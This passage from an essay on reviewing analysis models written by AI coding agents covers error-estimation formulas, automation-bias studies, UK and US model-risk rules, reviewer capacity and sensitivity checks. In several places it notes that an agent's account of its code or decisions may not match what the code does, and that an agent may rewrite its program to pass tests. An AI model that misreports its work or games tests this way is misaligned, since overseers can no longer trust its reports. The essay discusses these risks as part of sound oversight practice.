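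False alarms also make the estimate too high, because two reviewers rarely report the same one. If each list in the first example also contained three false alarms, the formula would give 15 × 13 / 6, or about 33. The analyst should therefore confirm each reported error before counting it.

### Whether reviewers trust AI too much

Gemini gave fluent reasons for its edits whether the edits were right or wrong, and experiments on how such explanations affect people have had mixed results. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer even when it was wrong. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found, in experiments with mazes, that explanations can make people less likely to accept wrong answers if they make the answers easier to check. An example where the code fails makes an edit easier to check, but a paragraph about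 why a formula looks wrong may not.

People may also stop looking where the AI system reports nothing. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who monitored a simulated flight with a usually reliable automatic aid missed more of the events that the aid failed to report than people who had no aid did.

This might explain why the AI-assisted teams in the 2024 experiment found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, but the evidence is weak. An earlier version of *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found more errors, and suggested that the others had relied on it too much. After Brodeur and colleagues revised the error counts, the pattern reversed, and the new difference could easily be due to chance.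 They also point out that the human-only teams may have found more errors because they tried harder.

### When nobody on the team wrote the code

A traditional inspection usually begins with a meeting in which the programmer explains the requirements and how the code works. If an agent wrote the code, reviewers can ask it to explain, but its explanation may not match what the code does, as Straus and Hall found with Claude Code's description of its sample. The reviewers then have to work out the purpose of each step from the specification.

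The AI-led teams are the closest test of analysts who no longer read code, and they found very few major errors. This result is a pessimistic guide to the future because the AI was so much weaker, but it may be optimistic in another way. Many of these researchers could read code and were only forbidden to do so for a day, so they probably knew what to ask. Analysts who have never written a merge or a regression may not think to ask how the program handles missing values. It is still unclear how quickly people lose this skill and how much it matters with better agents.

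The amount of code is a more immediate problem. *Thinking is Bad* recommends inspecting no more than about 200 lines in a session of about two hours, because people find fewer errors when they go faster. At that rate, a team of three needs 300 person-hours to inspect 10,000 lines, not counting preparation. A coding agent can write that much in a day. Most teams will therefore inspect only part of the code, and they should start with the lines that determine the results a decision depends on.

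## Overseeing scientific and policy models built by AI

A reviewer can report errors, but somebody else usually decides whether a model is good enough to use. After the failed rail competition of 2012, Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the most senior civil servant at the UK Treasury, reviewed how departments check their models. He recommended that one senior person be responsible for each important model. His review led to the first *AQuA Book* in 2015.

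### Who has to be satisfied

The second edition, which the Government Analysis Function published in July 2025, divides the work among four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis and signs off the specification. An analyst does the work and the first checks. An assurer reviews those checks, adds others and reports errors. An approver decides whether the evidence is good enough. One person must be accountable for each role. The same person can hold several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

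The new edition adds advice on AI but mostly treats AI as a "black box" model, whose inner workings people can't easily see. It has no separate rules for ordinary code written by AI. An agent can't be accountable, so the natural reading is that the person who runs it is the analyst and answers for its code. If that person uses a second agent to check the first, this still counts as the analyst's own checking, and somebody else has to act as assurer.

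All analysis needs some independent checking, but the amount depends on the stakes. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to check more if the method is new or complex, or if the decision relies heavily on that one analysis. Analysts usually can't change how much damage an error would do, so they have to make errors less likely. If the risk is still high, they should consider dropping the analysis. A medium risk needs the commissioner's agreement, and a low risk is acceptable. If a deadline leaves too little time for checking, analysts should tell users so in writing.

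These rules don't prevent every error. In 2023 the Department for Education announced school budgets for the following year that would have cost about 0.6% more than it had, because officials had processed forecast pupil numbers incorrectly. A test with a 1% tolerance would have missed this error. The department investigated why its own checks had failed and also published an independent review.

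### The rules in late 2026

From 2011, large American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and a third regulator replaced it with SR 26-2. How much a bank checks a model now depends on the model's materiality, meaning how much business depends on its output and what the bank uses it for. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes in its use.

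The Federal Reserve's guidance on managing model risk, SR 26-2, recommends "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error lacked that standing, because the firm's co-founder could overrule him. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices.

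The model risk guidance SR 26-2 excludes agents and generative AI, such as language models. A regression that predicts loan defaults is a traditional statistical model no matter who or what writes its code, so the guidance should still apply to the regression but not to the agent that wrote it. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the old framework did not suit language models but that removing it without a replacement is risky.

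In November the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its bank examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying AI systems by the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people supervise them. By this standard, an agent that drafts a model for someone to check is less risky than one that can put the model into use, even if both run the same language model. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks.

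In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they need. It covers both bought and in-house models, whatever technology they use, and the authority expects the checking to be proportionate. The authority made only small changes in April 2026. Under one of them, described in its *LIAF01/26* (2026), these banks should now also assess their management of stress-test models against SS1/23.

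| Rules | Apply to | Status in December 2026 | Ordinary model code written by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AQuA Book* | UK government analysis | Second edition since July 2025 | Covered like any other code |
| SR 26-2 | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 | Covered if the model is a traditional one |
| OCC framework | Examiners of banks that the OCC supervises | Issued in November 2026 | Concerns the agent more than the model |
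| SS1/23 | UK banks with approved internal models | In force, with small changes | Covered regardless of technology |

Regulators may issue further guidance. Two deputy governors of the Bank of England wrote in their *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to Chancellor* that they intended to build on SS1/23 in 2026. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) discusses the US agencies' plan to ask for public comments on generative AI and agents.

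Members of an industry group noted in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that banks often classify all generative AI systems as high risk, which makes proportionate checking difficult. If an organisation did the same with every model an agent helped to write, reviewers could no longer use the classification to decide where to spend their time.

### Whether checking can keep up

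Proportionate checking assumes that there are enough reviewers for the models that matter. Coding agents make it cheap to build models, but experts still have the same number of hours to review them. If an organisation builds M models a year, a share q of them contain a material error, and reviewers examine R models and find a share d of the errors in them, the expected number of faulty models left is

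q × (M − d × R).

Suppose a ministry builds 40 models a year and 10% have a material error. Its reviewers have 1,600 hours, enough to spend 40 hours on each model, and they find 60% of the errors. Of the four faulty models, an average of 1.6 remain faulty after review. With AI agents, the ministry builds 200 models a year, but the reviewers still have time for only 40. Even if the error rate halves to 5%, an average of 8.8 faulty models remain. The error rate would have to fall to 0.9% to bring that number back to 1.6.

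AI can also reduce the work of checking, because an agent can write tests, simulate data or reprogram the calculation for all 200 models. If these automatic checks catch 80% of every kind of error, only 1.8 faulty models remain, even with five times as many models. But if half the errors come from misreading the specification, and the checking agents misread it in the same way, the checks miss those errors and 5.3 faulty models remain.

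| Situation | Models | Faulty before checking | Faulty after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 40 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Agents, same error rate | 200 | 20 | 17.6 |
| Agents, half the error rate | 200 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Half the error rate, automatic checks catch 80% of all errors | 200 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Half the error rate, automatic checks catch 80% of coding slips but no misreadings | 200 | 10 | 5.3 |
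| As in the row above, but reviewers check all 200 specifications instead of 40 whole models | 200 | 10 | 3.0 |

In the last row, the reviewers spend eight hours on each model, comparing the commissioner's request with the agent's restatement of it, and leave the coding slips to the automatic checks. The figure of 3.0 assumes that they find 60% of the misreadings, which may be optimistic. But this is still better than fully reviewing 40 random models as long as they find more than about 14% of the misreadings.

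These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. Automatic checks also raise false alarms. If each of the 200 models produces one that takes an expert two hours to dismiss, the ministry loses 400 hours, a quarter of its review time. The models may also share code, and if they all use the same faulty discounting function, they will all be wrong. The Federal Reserve recommends assessing the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods.

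However, most of the extra models probably inform minor decisions. If the 40 most important models account for 80% of the possible damage, reviewing them covers most of the risk. Many of the others may replace a guess rather than a carefully checked model, and a model with a 5% chance of a material error can be better than a guess. So the number of faulty models may rise while decisions improve on average.

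Reviewers should still examine a random sample of the less important models, because otherwise nobody will know how many are faulty. The UK tax authority has a small team that reviews a sample of its business-critical models. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers examine 20 random models and find no errors, the share of faulty models could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If reviewers catch only 60% of the faulty models they examine, the share could be as high as 23%.

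An organisation can also train more reviewers. According to the Government Analysis Function, the UK's energy department runs sessions in which staff from across government examine a sabotaged model. Such exercises may matter more if analysts stop writing code themselves.

### Finding the calculations that could reverse a decision

The same reasoning applies within a model, since errors in only some of the calculations can change the decision. For example, a ministry might be deciding whether to fund insulation for 20,000 homes. A coding agent has written the cost-benefit model, which adds up 30 years of benefits, discounted at 3% a year, and subtracts the costs. The benefits come to 120 million euros and the costs to 105 million, a net benefit of 15 million, so the ministry plans to go ahead.

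To find out which calculations matter, the analyst changes one at a time until the net benefit reaches zero. Economists call the value at that point the switching value.

| Calculation | Result | Change that would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Energy savings | €84 million | 18% lower |
| Carbon savings | €24 million | 63% lower |
| Health benefits | €12 million | None, unless they become negative |
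| Installation | €100 million | 15% higher |
| Administration | €5 million | Four times as high |
| Discount factor for all benefits | 19.6 | 12.5% lower |
| Number of homes | 20,000 | 75% lower |

The decision to fund the project depends mainly on the energy savings, the installation cost and the discounting. The health benefits may be the most uncertain figure in the model, but the project would be worth funding without them. The number of homes hardly affects the decision either, because it changes the benefits and the installation cost in the same proportion.

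The analyst then considers which mistakes could be that large. If the code numbers the years from zero, the benefits are 3% too high, and the correct net benefit is still 11.5 million euros. But the code might use energy prices that rise with inflation and discount them at a rate meant for constant prices, the same kind of confusion as in the rail competition. At 2% annual inflation, this would overstate the energy savings by 32%. The correct savings would be about 64 million euros, and the project would lose 5 million.

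An expert with 40 hours for the review could spend about half on the energy savings, which the agent estimated by comparing the meter readings of insulated and uninsulated homes. Someone who has not seen the agent's code could write a second version of this estimate from the raw readings. Another ten hours could go to tracing the installation cost back to builders' quotes and checking the discounting against an exact formula and the price basis in the specification. The remaining ten would be enough to go through the whole specification and do simple checks elsewhere, such as counting rows, and the health benefits would not need to be programmed again.

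Changing one figure at a time can miss the effect of combined errors. If the energy savings are 9% lower and the installation cost is 9% higher, the project loses money, although neither change alone would reverse the decision. The analyst can allow for this by making each check strict enough to detect an error of 3 million euros, a fifth of the margin. For the energy savings, that means a tolerance of 3.6%.

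Sensitivity analysis also relies on the code it is meant to help check. If the agent typed the energy price directly into a formula, changing the price in the input file has no effect, and the model wrongly appears insensitive to it. If the agent left out a cost, such as repairs, the analysis has no input to vary for it. A rough hand calculation using the main quantities from the specification can reveal both problems.

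### The record an overseer needs

The approver will probably not read the code, so the decision to use a model depends on the record that comes with it. The Government Analysis Function's list of documents for this includes the specification, logs of data, assumptions and decisions, the test plan with its results, the model's limits and a statement of the checks done. For AI-written code, it makes sense to add which agent and AI model wrote the code, what instructions they received and who could see the tests. The record for the insulation model might look like this:

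| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification | Signed by the commissioner on 2 March; all amounts at 2026 prices; first benefit one year after installation |
| Versions | Identifiers for the exact code and meter data, the AI model's version and its full instructions |
| Decisions | Homes with under ten months of readings left out; proposed by the agent, accepted by the analyst |
| Tests | Plan and tolerances saved on 9 March, before the first full run; 41 passed and 2 failed |
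| Failures | One coding error, corrected; one faulty test, replaced, with reasons for both |
| Independent checks | Second version of the energy savings, 1.2% lower; the two versions treat replaced meters differently |
| Known gaps | Nobody checked the health benefits; the readings come from only two regions |
| Expiry date | Do not use after energy prices change by more than 10% |
| Responsible people | The names of the analyst, assurer and approver |

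Version control software, which stores every change to a file with a time and an author, can show that the analyst set the tolerances before seeing the results. These records are easy to fake on one person's computer but much harder to fake if the analyst sends the plan to the assurer first. The failures also belong in the record, because they show how often the agent had to rewrite its program to pass the tests.

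The decisions log deserves particular attention because agents make many small choices without asking. An agent can easily write the log, but somebody needs to check at least part of it against the code, since the agent may describe its work incorrectly.

Journals seldom ask authors for a separate specification or tolerances fixed in advance. Some employ staff, such as the American Economic Association's data editor, to rerun a paper's code before publication, but rerunning the code can't show whether it follows the method in the article.

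Journals are more open than UK government departments, because anyone can examine shared code years later. Departments should publish a list of their business-critical models every year, but they can choose whether to publish the code.

Published guidance for scientists who use coding agents, such as The Transmitter's guide and the instructions by Qin and Xu and by Cunningham, focuses on how to write and audit the code. It recommends good working habits but doesn't cover who else should be satisfied with the result before a government acts on it.

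### Does a person have to understand every line?

Some errors are much easier to find by reading the code than by testing it, such as the hospital model's wrong start date and the incorrect shortcuts in the compression library. Understanding the code also helps when circumstances change. Public Health England's program worked until case numbers rose, and only someone who knew about the row limit could have predicted the failure. It also seems to mean little to call someone responsible for a calculation they can't explain.

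Few analysts have ever understood every line of code their results depend on. They use statistical libraries they have never read and rely on other people's tests. Banks buy models whose code the seller keeps secret, and the Federal Reserve still recommends that they validate these models by studying the design and comparing the output with actual outcomes. Reading code is also less reliable than it feels, because a person working alone may miss most of the errors in a program. An exact comparison of outputs on thousands of inputs can be better evidence that code is correct than a tired reader's approval.

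Tests provide the strongest evidence when they can compare a model's output with that of a trusted program or with a steady supply of real outcomes. Someone who speeds up a program and gets identical output on a wide range of real data has little to gain from reading every line. A policy model often has neither kind of comparison. A country will try a particular pension reform only once, so its forecasts can't be checked against repeated outcomes, as a bank's forecasts of loan defaults can. The tests for such a model come mostly from the specification, so if the tests and the code misread it in the same way, only a person who understands the calculation is likely to notice.

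A sensible compromise is for somebody to understand every calculation that could reverse the decision, and for tests to cover the rest. If the insulation model has 3,000 lines, one person reading carefully at 100 lines an hour needs 30 hours. The energy savings, installation cost and discounting might take up 150 lines, which would take an hour and a half to read. The reader also has to confirm that no other part of the program changes these results, which is easier if the specification requires the agent to keep these calculations separate. This compromise will probably not satisfy people who think public decisions require fully understood models, and it may look too cautious if agents' error rates keep falling.

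Regulators are having a similar debate about keeping a "human in the loop", a person who approves each step an AI system takes. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested in May that overall accountability matters more. A person who approves hundreds of steps a day will probably examine few of them. But making someone accountable has the same weakness if that person has no time to study the evidence. An approver with 200 models a year and one day a week for this work has about two hours for each, barely enough to read the specification and the list of known gaps.
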